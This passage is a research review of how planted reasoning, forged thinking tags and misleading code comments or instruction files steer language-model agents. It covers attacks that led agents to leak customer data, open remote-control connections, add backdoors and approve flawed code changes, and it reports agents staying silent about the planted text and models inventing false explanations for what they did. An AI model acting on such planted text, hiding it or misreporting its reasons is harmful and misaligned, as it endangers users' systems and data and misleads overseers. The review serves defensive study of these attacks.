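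A model could recognise a document as false when its only task was to check it, yet accept the same document's conclusion while writing a report. Before the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues had five models check each document with the help of web search, and kept only documents that all five judged misleading. The five included all three models that ran the open agents.

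## Do agents act on reasoning planted in files and tool outputs, and do they report it?

A user can catch a research agent's false conclusion when reading its report, but an agent with a command line or a payment account may act before anyone reads its answer. If the refund assistant accepts letter (c) and can send money itself, the shop depends on it to mention that the letter contained something odd.

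Ye and colleagues found that imitated thinking could get an agent to leak secrets, but every web page in that test also contained a command. In November 2026, Illendula and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tested commands and imitated thinking separately on newer open models. They also recorded whether the agents told the user about the planted text.

### Direct requests for customer data

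In the first part of the study, the researchers gave each model a made-up financial database of 150 customers, including account numbers, balances and Social Security numbers, and told it not to share personal data with the user. The user then sent a short passage of imitated thinking directly, rather than in a document, followed by a request for the data. Without such a passage, the models always refused.

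The researchers wrote 100 passages. Some were claims that the model had already verified the user, some were reasons for sharing the data, and others looked like session notes or access logs. The researchers tested each passage on three models, ten times per model with thinking tags around it and ten times without, for a total of 6,000 tests. The table shows how often the models leaked data.

| Model | Without tags | With thinking tags | Difference |
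|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.8% | 13.4% | +9.6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 13.5% | +3.7 points |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 11.8% | 10.6% | −1.2 points |

The tags made the passages succeed much more often on GLM, somewhat more often on the smaller Qwen model and not detectably more often on the larger one. Most of the increase on GLM came from passages that imitated the structure of a model's output, such as nested blocks of thinking. Those passages succeeded 1.2% of the time without tags and 17.5% with them.

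A leak was any appearance of a complete database value in the model's output, including its reasoning trace. Of the 629 leaks, 67.7% appeared only in the answer, 20.8% only in the trace and 11.4% in both. Leaks in the trace are weak evidence that a model accepted the passage's argument, because models sometimes recognised that they were under attack and still wrote out protected data while thinking about it.

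Illendula and colleagues warn that removing the tags can move leaks from the answer into the trace, where users and some monitoring software won't see them. Their percentages support this for only one of the two models they cite, Qwen3.8-27B, where removing the tags raised trace-only leaks from about 18 to 33 per 1,000 runs. On GLM-5.3-Flash, trace-only leaks fell from about 19 to 11 per 1,000 runs, but they became a larger share of all leaks because the other leaks fell by a larger proportion.

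### An agent summarises a document

In the second part, a user asked an agent to summarise an ordinary business document stored on the agent's machine. The document contained text planted to make the agent open a connection that would let an outsider control the machine and read secrets stored on it. In the other version, the planted text was meant to make the agent copy a code repository from an internal server, add a backdoor and upload the result.

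The targets were MiniMax-M2.5, with 230 billion parameters, and GLM-5.2, with 750 billion. Illendula and colleagues used three kinds of planted text for each task:

- A planted instruction presented the malicious task as a hidden security exercise and listed the steps.
- For imitated thinking in the target's own style, the researchers openly asked the target to do the exercise, then copied the reasoning trace it produced into the document.
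- For imitated thinking in another style, they used the trace that the other model had produced for the same task.

They tested each text with and without thinking tags, fifty times per combination, for 1,200 runs in all. Every run started on a fresh set of machines, and a reviewer read every transcript to decide whether the agent had completed the malicious task. Each cell below gives the success rate with tags, then without.

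| Planted text | MiniMax, remote control | MiniMax, backdoor | GLM, remote control | GLM, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| MiniMax's style | 42% → 8% | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% |
| GLM's style | 20% → 6% | 14% → 2% | 16% → 2% | 0% → 0% |

The instruction failed in all 400 of its runs. Planted text that imitated MiniMax's thinking style, with tags, got the model to complete the malicious task in almost half of its runs. An agent asked for a summary is very unlikely to install a backdoor unprompted, so the planted text must have caused these actions.

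GLM was much harder to mislead. Planted reasoning in its own style, with tags, worked in 16% of the remote control runs, and nothing in its own style worked on the backdoor task. GLM's traces had some success on MiniMax, but MiniMax's traces worked on GLM only once in 200 runs. Someone attacking the refund assistant would therefore want to know which model the shop used and have samples of its reasoning. The study assumes that the attacker has both, which are easier to get with an open model.

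### Style or plan?

The planted traces differed from the instruction in content as well as style. They contained the target's own plan for the task, with steps that suited its way of working. The target had also written them in response to an open request, so they read as though it had already decided to go ahead, whereas the instruction still had to persuade the agent.

Technical help from a good plan is unlikely to be the main reason for the higher success rate, although it could contribute without making the text more persuasive, because an attack counted only if the agent finished the task. The instruction also came with steps and hints, and MiniMax reported it to the user in at least 98% of runs. Since MiniMax evidently detected the instruction and flagged it as a concern, it doesn't appear to have tried the task and got stuck.

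Comparing the two styles on MiniMax is fairer, since both traces contain a plan and treat the task as approved. With tags, the rates were 42% for MiniMax's own trace and 20% for GLM's on one task, and 50% and 14% on the other. But the plans came from different models, and MiniMax's own plan may be easier for it to carry out.

Illendula and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest swapping style and content. A researcher could rewrite MiniMax's plan in GLM's style and GLM's plan in MiniMax's style, then test all four versions. If style is responsible, MiniMax should follow either plan when it is written in MiniMax's style. Ye and colleagues saw a large drop when they rewrote imitated thinking in ordinary prose, so style probably plays some part here too, but the Texas figures don't show how much.

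### What tags add to style

Ye and colleagues concluded from their probes that models identify reasoning mostly by its style, even when a tag contradicts that style. On MiniMax, however, the same text in the model's own style succeeded about five times as often with thinking tags as without them. The tagged instruction, which wasn't written in that style, never worked.

Ye and colleagues changed the genuine tags that an application puts around text, whereas the attacker in the Texas study wrote tags inside the document. If the software passed those tags on as ordinary characters, they were one more feature that made the text look like reasoning, which fits a broad version of the style account. If the software turned them into real markers, MiniMax was responding to tags that the application should have blocked. The study doesn't report which happened, but in either case the outcome on MiniMax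 depended on more than prose style.

In the first part of the study, GLM-5.3-Flash was the model most sensitive to thinking tags, although its developers had already moved to a different format for separating reasoning from answers. Illendula and colleagues suggest that models may retain the meaning of tags they no longer use. If so, filtering out only the tags a model currently uses would miss others it responds to.

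Forged tags can also make an agent act on planted text that contains no reasoning. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) put instructions in tool outputs and wrapped them in forged system and user tags. The average attack success rate rose from 5.2% to 32.1% on AgentDojo and from 15.1% to 45.9% on InjecAgent, another benchmark of attacks on agents. The paper then added a single word of agreement inside thinking tags, which raised success in five of six comparisons, by 0.7 to 12 points, and lowered it by 3 points in the sixth. One word contains no argument, so the gains must come from the appearance that the model has already agreed.

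The same study also planted invented conversations in which a user and an assistant work through why the malicious action is needed and the assistant agrees to it. These come closer to planted reasoning, and their effect varied widely. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 acted on such a conversation 0.1% of the time in plain text and 71.5% of the time when forged role tags separated the turns, although the reasons given were the same. On AgentDojo, Qwen3-235B acted on the plain-text conversation 60.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for a plain instruction. A made-up case for an action can therefore work without forged tags on some models and tasks.

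### What the final answer leaves out

The reviewer in the Texas study also noted whether the agent's final answer mentioned the planted text. The next table shows how often the answer omitted it, again with tags first and then without.

| Planted text | MiniMax, remote control | MiniMax, backdoor | GLM, remote control | GLM, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 2% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 18% → 0% | 4% → 6% |
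| MiniMax's style | 71% → 65% | 68% → 40% | 92% → 22% | 86% → 42% |
| GLM's style | 80% → 91% | 77% → 84% | 100% → 98% | 90% → 90% |

Agents nearly always told the user about the planted instruction but usually didn't mention the imitated thinking, although both pointed to the same malicious task in the same document. The instruction published for the remote control task contains no request for secrecy, so the attacker doesn't seem to have asked for the silence.

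Illendula and colleagues conclude that thinking tags suppress disclosure. Their figures clearly support this for text in MiniMax's style, where GLM's rate of silence rose from 22% without tags to 92% with them. For text in GLM's style, the tags made no difference on GLM, and MiniMax was silent slightly less often with them.

The table doesn't support their claim that the most successful attacks were the least visible. The most successful attack worked 50% of the time and went unmentioned in 68% of runs. In every combination where at least 90% of the answers didn't mention the attack, it succeeded at most 16% of the time. An agent that treats the planted passage as irrelevant and summarises the rest of the document has done its job, but its user would probably want to know that someone had tampered with the file.

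The worst case for the user is an agent that carries out the attack and then gives an ordinary summary. The study doesn't report how often that happened. With MiniMax on the backdoor task, the attack succeeded in 50% of runs and the agent stayed silent in 68%. If both figures cover the same runs, the attack succeeded and the agent stayed silent in between 18% and 50% of them.

In the public competition, Dziemian and colleagues asked participants to get an agent to take a harmful action and give no sign of it in the final answer. Success rates across thirteen models ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those attackers could try to influence the agent's final answer directly, whereas the Texas agents often kept quiet even though the attacker apparently did nothing to make them. That silence may be harder to guard against with a rule about suspicious orders.

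### Text placed directly in the reasoning trace

For imitated reasoning in a document to work through mistaken authorship, the model has to take the text for its own reasoning and then act on it. Researchers can skip the first step by writing the text directly into the model's reasoning trace, after a genuine reasoning tag. The model then continues from it as it would from anything else it had written. This is a stronger test of whether a model acts on the reasoning in its trace, but it doesn't show that a document could have the same effect, because someone who writes a document normally can't write in the trace.

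In *Breaking ReAct Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2024) planted a harmless request, such as a simple arithmetic problem, ahead of a malicious request in a tool's output. Across four models, this raised the attack's average success rate from 41.9% to 81.8%. They call it a foot-in-the-door attack, after the finding in psychology that people who agree to a small favour are more likely to agree to a bigger one. They attribute the increase to the agent writing both requests into its next thought as things to do, and rarely reconsidering anything already in its thoughts.

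To test this, the researchers wrote the thought themselves, stating that the agent would carry out the malicious request. GPT-4o-mini then followed 95.4% of the attacks, up from 9.3%. The four models averaged 87.8%, or 97.1% when the harmless request was also present. Even a thought that mentioned only the harmless request raised the average from 81.8% to 93.0%.

Text in the trace wasn't always more effective than text in a tool's output. On the two Llama models, the inserted thought worked 78% and 80% of the time without the harmless request, while the request alone, planted in the tool's output, worked 96% and 94%. The inserted thoughts stated a decision without arguing for it, so the study is better evidence that agents stick to a plan they seem to have made than that they adopt other people's arguments. All four models are also old by now.

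Hao and colleagues asked models 50 questions whose answers are lists that normally include an expected item, such as Einstein. Each inserted passage combined a decision to leave the item out with a reason. For Einstein, the plausible reason was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, and the hostile reason was that he was human and the model hated humans. The study collected 100 answers per question from each of three models under each of three conditions, for a total of 45,000 samples. The table shows how often the expected item still appeared.

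| Model | Nothing inserted | Plausible reason | Hostile reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

The inserted text clearly changed the answers. It is less clear whether the reasons contributed, because every insertion included both a reason and the decision to omit the item, and none included the decision alone. A sensible reason worked about as well as hatred of humans on Qwen3-235B, with a difference of one point, and less well on the other two models. But the hostile version was also more forceful, with capital letters and a repeated order to omit the item. In Ye and colleagues' chat test, too, absurd reasons worked nearly as well as plausible ones.

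These lists have no single right answer, so a list of great scientists without Einstein is odd but not false. But the refund assistant has a delivery record that contradicts the planted conclusion. A model might resist an inserted thought more when it can check it against evidence, and the study has no questions that allow such a check.

### Asking the model why

Hao and colleagues then asked each model why it hadn't mentioned the expected item. They counted an answer as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. Another language model graded the answers, and human annotators largely agreed with its grades.

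| Model | Disclosed a plausible reason | Disclosed a hostile reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

When the models didn't disclose the inserted reason, they often made up another. For instance, a model asked about Einstein might say it had prioritized scientists whose main work was in the 20th century.

These rates could be too low, depending on when the researchers asked the question. The paper says in one place that they asked it only when the item was missing, and in another that they asked it for all 30,000 answers with inserted text. If they asked it every time, many models had to explain an omission that hadn't occurred. DeepSeek-R1 left the item out of only 56.4% of its lists when given a plausible reason. If all its disclosures came from those lists, the rate among them would be about 63%, not 35%. The same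 correction would raise its rate for hostile reasons only from 5% to 7%, so it would still rarely disclose those.

In a case study by the same researchers, the system prompt told the model that its thinking was private and that the user couldn't see it without permission. A published answer from the Einstein question describes the model's thinking in much the same way, which suggests that the main experiment may have used a similar prompt. Telling a model that its thinking is private gives it some reason not to repeat that thinking to the user.

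The researchers also examined Qwen3-8B's internal activity while it gave its made-up explanations, and found that it resembled patterns linked to flattery and, less strongly, dishonesty. The correlations they report, up to 0.56 for flattery, are the highest among the items they tested. This is weak evidence that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

The case study bears more directly on planted documents. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for the five most important American presidents and put the same hostile text about Abraham Lincoln in three places. The model left Lincoln off the list every time. When the text was in the user's message, the model told the user that they had asked it to omit Lincoln. When the text was in the system prompt, the model's reasoning referred to it as something in "the assistant's think section", but its answer gave historical criteria instead. When the text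 was in the reasoning trace, the model treated the omission as its own decision and again gave the user historical reasons.

This result comes from one question on one model, and the inserted text itself described the omission as the model's own decision. Still, it suggests why the Texas agents reported instructions but not imitated thinking. An agent can report an odd passage if it sees the passage as part of the document, but if it takes the passage for its own reasoning, it has nothing unusual to report. Training may be a simpler explanation, since developers teach agents to warn users about commands in documents, and imitated thinking may not look enough like a command to trigger the warning. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could wait for a run in which the agent doesn't mention the passage, then ask it where the passage came from.

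### Figures from the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI now include figures for indirect prompt injection in their system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out within days of each other in September, and both use a benchmark from Gray Swan, the company behind the public competition. The benchmark consists of about 1,800 attacks from such competitions, and the table shows the estimated chance that at least one of fifteen attempts succeeds.

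| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The two companies used slightly different sets of attacks. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection but tested GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on. The figure for Gemini comes from a competitor. According to VentureBeat, Google wrote in its Gemini 3 model card that the model resisted injection better than before, but gave no absolute rates.

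The rates depend heavily on the attacker. In coding tasks, Anthropic also used a stronger automated attacker, which it deliberately favored by letting it train on the same forty scenarios used in the test. The attacker succeeded in 56.9% of attempts on Fable 5.1, or 12.8% once Anthropic turned on software that checks tool outputs for injections. Every success without that software came from requests that a safety filter had passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 resisted the attack in all 2,826 requests it answered itself. Users who choose Fable 5.1 can therefore still get answers from the less resistant Opus 4.8.

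OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol vary just as much from test to test. Sol resisted 96.2% of the indirect attacks in OpenAI's automated evaluation. In another test, an agent doing a browsing task came across message board posts encouraging it to reveal private information or approve improper access. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, and Sol followed the posts in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it resisted 99.8% of the attacks in the automated evaluation.

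Neither card's section on prompt injection describes a separate test of text written like a model's reasoning. Anthropic defines an injection there as a hidden instruction. The nearest published figure from a laboratory concerns GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI uses to attack its other models. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of indirect injection scenarios, which use planted instructions, against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. An early version also discovered what OpenAI calls Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks, which succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol (The Hacker News, 2026). The user supplies the imitated thinking directly in these attacks, so the improvement may not carry over to documents.

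Some of Gray Swan's attacks may contain imitated thinking, since the competitors could write what they liked. But the company chose attacks that worked on many different models, which probably made the benchmark less likely to include text that imitates one model's thinking, however dangerous that text was to that model. In the Texas study, the text that succeeded in 42% of remote control runs on MiniMax failed in every such run on GLM. Illendula and colleagues recommend that companies test each model they deploy with attacks written in that model's own reasoning style.

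## Do misleading explanations in code comments change what models conclude about code?

A comment is a note that a programmer writes in a program for other people to read. The computer ignores comments when it runs the program, so a wrong one can stay there for years without breaking anything. A language model reads the comments and the code as one text, and both are useful to it.

Accurate comments are useful evidence. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026), models fixed more bugs when the code came with comments, even if their training examples had none. A comment can record what the programmer wanted, which is hard to infer from code that does the wrong thing. It can also record facts from elsewhere in the project, such as that another part of the program has already checked that a list isn't empty, which a model that sees only one file can't confirm.

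In *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026), comments written by a stronger model and placed at the start of a weaker model's answer improved the weaker model's code only when the comments were correct. The survey *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025) describes an earlier study in which incorrect documentation made models much worse at understanding code, while missing documentation made little difference.

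### A function with the wrong description

Suppose someone asks a model what `compute(4)` returns, given this function:

```python
# Returns True if n is odd
def compute(n):
    return n % 2 == 0
```

The last line divides `n` by 2 and checks whether the remainder is 0. For 4 it is, so the function returns True. Without the comment, the model will probably get this right. The comment may lead it to reason that 4 isn't odd and answer False without working through the last line. It may also calculate True, notice the comment, and look for a reason to answer False instead.

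This comment is a bare claim. A planted argument would add steps: 4 leaves a remainder of 0, Python treats 0 as false, so the function returns False. The first two steps are true, but the conclusion is wrong because the function returns the result of comparing the remainder with 0, not the remainder itself.

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 45 short Python functions. Each function had one version in which the comment and names agreed with the code and two in which they conflicted, such as "even" with "odd". One conflict came from a small change to the comment or a name, and the other from a small change to the code. On average, the conflicts lowered the share of correct predictions by 39.7 percentage points. Up to 49% of a model's answers matched the misleading words. The drop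 probably overstates how often such conflicts mislead these models, because the researchers included only conflicts that affected at least one of the four.

They also copied the internal activity at single words from one version of a function to the other. Doing this at "odd" in an early layer switched Qwen2.5-7B's preferred answer, as expected, since it is nearly the same as changing the word. But copying the activity at the 0 in the code also had a strong effect in later layers, so the comment seems to have changed how the model represented the code itself.

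When a comment contradicted the code, the expected results in the models' tests matched the code's behaviour 18.5 to 43.9 percentage points less often. Abdelsalam and colleagues count these mismatches as errors, which is debatable. If the programmer wanted a check for odd numbers, as the comment said, a test based on the comment would fail and expose the bug. Tests that pass whether the code follows the comment or not are worse, and up to 15% did. For example, if the comment describes a limit of more than 30 days and the code applies it from day 30, a test with 48 days won't reveal the difference.

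### CodeCrash

In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of whether models can predict a program's output when it contains misleading text. They used 800 short synthetic functions from the CRUXEval benchmark and 479 questions from LiveCodeBench, which are based on people's solutions to programming puzzles. The 17 standard models they tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, all far behind current models.

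The researchers used three kinds of misleading text. The first was comments that plainly contradicted the code beside them. The second was similar messages in print statements, which the computer runs but which only display text without affecting the result. The third was a plausible but wrong hint about what the function returns. The table gives average losses compared with the same code without comments. The last two columns show relative losses, so a fall from 60% to 45% correct counts as 25%.

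| Misleading text | Points lost, direct answer | Relative loss, direct answer | Relative loss, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory comments | 13.5 | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| Contradictory print statements | 13.3 | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| Wrong hint about the result | 11.1 | 19.7% | 6.2% |

Some of the accuracy loss may come from clutter, since the tests included no harmless comments for comparison. Inserting useless code lowered the models' accuracy by 6.5 points on average. On the LiveCodeBench questions, though, it lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points, while the misleading text lowered it by 15 to 18. A wrong hint reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on those questions from 73.8% to 41.8%.

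The published paper's headline figures are an average loss of 23.2%, or 13.8% with step-by-step reasoning. These figures also cover changes to the code's structure, such as renamed variables. Structural changes made up half of the weighted average in an earlier version.

Reasoning helped most against the wrong hints. A model that works through the code gets its own result to compare with the hint. Reasoning helped least with print statements, perhaps because a model tracing the program line by line has to include them. Lam and colleagues also told three models to ignore comments, which raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points when the models answered directly. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 82.1%, still below its 92.1% on code without comments.

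Three reasoning models took the same test, one of them at two effort levels. These are their results on LiveCodeBench with wrong hints. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Model | Correct without hint | Points lost with hint | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 19.6 | 240 → 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 28.4 | 1,084 → 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 0.6 | 906 → 2,597 |
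| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 1.0 | 1,518 → 3,713 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B almost always kept to the right answer but needed more than twice as much reasoning. o3-mini lost more accuracy at higher reasoning effort. Some of its high-effort runs reached the 20,000-token limit, so unfinished answers may account for part of that loss.

On four of the 479 questions, QwQ-32B wrote more than 32,000 tokens. In one case, it correctly worked out that the answer was −1, then noticed a comment giving it as 12. It went through the code repeatedly, tried to find a way to reach 12, and finally wrote "Hmm" more than 12,000 times. In their conference slides, Lam and colleagues use "rationalisation" for the attempt to justify a hint and distinguish it from "distraction", in which a comment draws the model's attention away from the code.

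A model that rationalises a wrong comment isn't adopting planted reasoning, because the comment supplies only the conclusion and the model invents the steps. CodeCrash therefore shows that bare claims about code can mislead models, but not whether a wrong comment would mislead them more if it included an argument, such as the one about Python treating 0 as false.

### Copying a name without believing anything

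A model that analyses code usually repeats names from the code in its reasoning trace, for instance by writing that it will look at `compute` next. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Copy to Think*, asked whether an attacker could exploit this. They used a model's internals to search for a function name that, once copied into the model's reasoning, would make particular words likely to come next. Depending on the name, the model might stop early, refuse the task or call safe code vulnerable.

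Such a name gives the model no reason to think the code is unsafe. It influences the model only through the words that tend to follow it, so another name with the same meaning should have no effect, while a persuasive comment should still work when reworded.

The evidence for these attacks is preliminary. Li and colleagues ran their main tests on one model with 1.5 billion parameters and one 35-line program. In the simplest version, which fixed the text leading up to the copied name, they achieved all five intended effects. In a more realistic version, two of the five failed. They estimated that finding a name that worked across many reasoning traces would take 80 days, or more than 8,000 days if it also had to work for different user requests, so they didn't try.

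### Out-of-date project rules

Current coding agents also read instruction files, in which a team records how it wants its code written. Like comments, these files go out of date. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%.

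Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) found that an outdated standard can be worse than none. Its agent chose the better form every time when a written standard agreed with the code, 33% of the time when it had only the code, and never when the standard specified the worse form.

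Claude Code evidently understood what the code did but treated the file as the authority on what the code should do. A team that had just changed its rules would want this behavior, and the agents had no way to know that the file was the outdated source. When Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's instructions that gave existing code precedence over documentation, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices.

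Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to agents receiving the file as an instruction and the code as a tool's output. Their results fit this explanation but don't isolate its effect, because the file always arrived as an instruction. A direct test would put the same rule in an ordinary document that the agent opens itself.

### Persuading an automated reviewer

Many software projects use models to review proposed changes for security flaws. The model receives the changed code and a description written by the person who proposed it, who may want to hide a flaw.

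Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, first gave six models 247 files with known flaws and 250 files in which programmers had fixed such flaws. The request either was neutral or included a firm assurance that the file had no flaw of a particular kind. The table shows how often four of the models reported a flaw, first with the neutral request and then with the assurance.

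| Model | Flawed files | Fixed files |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 96.8% → 2.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% → 53.8% | 95.2% → 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | 95.7% → 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | 88.0% → 71.2% |

GPT-4o-mini had little skill to lose before its collapse, since it originally reported flaws in nearly every file, fixed or not. All four models score below 0.7 on d′, a measure of how well they tell flawed files from fixed ones, with or without the assurance. The assurance mainly made them less likely to report flaws. These scores are somewhat too low, because about a quarter of a sample of reports on fixed files pointed to real, unrelated bugs.

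*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in eight models when the code stayed fixed but its supposed author, the wording of the task or an earlier verdict changed. Alarming versions of these details made the models report more flaws in both good and bad code, often without identifying the actual flaw in the bad code.

In these tests, the assurance was part of the request or background information. Alexopoulos and colleagues then put persuasive text in the descriptions and comments of 33 code changes that brought back known flaws, and had Claude Code or a commercial reviewer called CodeRabbit check them. With a neutral description, 4 of the 33 passed. Plain assurances, such as a claim that an expert had written the code, overturned only one rejection in 264 tests, and that reversal didn't hold up when the researchers repeated the review. The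 assurances sometimes made the reviewer suspicious.

Arguments tailored to each change did much better than the assurances. The first versions got 15 of the 33 changes approved, and the total rose to 32 after the researchers had a model revise the arguments for the rejected ones. The first versions were written without feedback from the reviewer, so extra attempts don't explain their advantage. In repeat reviews, approved changes passed again 76% of the time with Claude Code and 66% with CodeRabbit.

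One description included a mathematical proof that the change couldn't expose records to people without permission, and the reviewer rated the change 10 out of 10 for security. The proof assumed that the software still enforced permissions correctly, but the change removed the code that did this. Like letter (b) about the refund, the proof combined valid steps with a false premise that the reader could have checked.

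*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) also found that false assurances in comments had little effect. Across eight models and 100 short programs with one security flaw each, the comments changed detection rates by at most 5 percentage points in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant. However, Thornton didn't revise the comments in response to the models' answers. Some failures may also have been scored as detections, because any answer containing a keyword for the flaw counted. By contrast, *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that comments claiming authority or correctness swayed every model it tested, but those models were judging whether code was correct rather than searching for security flaws.

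In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found that comments written as step-by-step analysis swayed automated reviewers more than plain notes did. They also found that screening comments beforehand helped more than warning the model.

When Alexopoulos and colleagues removed the descriptions and, where necessary, the other accompanying text, the reviewers rejected 28 of the 32 approved changes. Four still passed, the same number as with a neutral description. Removing all comments also discards the honest ones, and Thornton warns that this makes weaker models miss more flaws. The evidence for this is thin. It is mainly a drop from 93% to 89% in one model, which had also scored 89% on the original code without comments. A reviewer could instead judge the code before reading what its author wrote about it.

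## Does marking where text came from stop adoption?

The shop's software can identify who wrote the refund letter because the customer uploaded it through the shop's website. Provenance tagging passes that information to the model. The software can mark the text, and the model's developer can train the model to respect the marks or build them into its internal representation of every word. Software can also check signed records of authorship without involving the model.

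A mark should help with letter (c), which contains a finished check written in the style of the assistant's own reasoning, because the mark shows that the assistant didn't do the check. It should help less with letter (b), where the customer openly makes the argument and the mark doesn't reveal that the delivery date is false. Nearly all tests of marks have used planted instructions rather than planted reasoning, so the evidence about either letter is mostly indirect.

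### Marks in the text

In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) proposed three ways to make outside text look different from the rest of the input: putting delimiters before and after a document, inserting a marker between all its words, or encoding the whole document in a format such as base64, which capable models can read. They used the prompt to explain the mark and tell the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

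With a marker between words, the argument in letter (b) would reach the assistant like this:

> The^parcel^arrived^on^April^2.^April^20^is^eighteen^days^later.^The^shop^allows^thirty^days,^so^a^refund^is^due.

The shop's prompt would explain that a caret between words means the customer wrote the text. Letter (c) would have these carets too, however much it sounded like the assistant. But the false date and the argument in letter (b) would be as readable as before.

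Hines and colleagues tested these marks on 1,000 documents, each containing a command to forget earlier instructions and reply with one keyword. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the command worked about 60% of the time in one summarising test, and delimiters cut that rate by about half. Interleaved markers lowered it to 3.1%, and encoding lowered it to zero. The markers did not measurably lower scores on four language benchmarks. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not GPT-4, much worse at its tasks. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

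An attacker who learns the delimiters can write them into the document. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend random markers that change with every request. If the software picks five characters from a set of thirty, an attacker has a one in 24 million chance of guessing the marker. They report no tests of such attacks.

They also say they don't know why the marks work. Google's experience with Gemini suggests the reason may have little to do with showing where text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email, which worked mainly by splitting the words that trigger an attack so that the model no longer read them in the usual way. A planted argument has no trigger words to split, but text that imitates a model's thinking does rely on typical phrases, so the markers might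 weaken it by breaking up those phrases. Neither study tested this.

### Training a model to respect the marks

A model may not follow a prompt's instruction to distrust marked text, so developers also train models to treat sources differently. Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which system prompts outrank user messages and tool outputs come last. Training on this ranking makes a model more likely to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. This training still relies on the model identifying sources by their role tags, and Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can override its tag.

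*StruQ* (2024) uses reserved delimiters to separate instructions from data and filters those delimiters out of incoming documents. It then trains the model to ignore any instructions in the data. An attacker might get around the filter with slightly altered delimiters. These fooled a model without this training nearly as often as the real ones did, but no longer worked after the training.

*SecAlign* (2024) trains the model on pairs of answers to a document that contains an added instruction. One answer does the user's task, the other obeys the added instruction, and the model learns to prefer the first. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that this training badly hurt agents' performance. SecAlign had always put the added instruction at the end of the document, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction it read, even when it came from the user. *Meta-SecAlign*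 sometimes puts the added instruction first, and uses the model's own earlier answers as training examples. The table shows its results for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Measure | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks completed (AgentDojo) | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded on the agent | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Fixed attacks in documents | 95.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
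| Attacks optimised against the model | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

The share of completed tasks rose only for this Llama model, which often failed to call its tools properly before the training. For Qwen3.6-27B, the share fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%.

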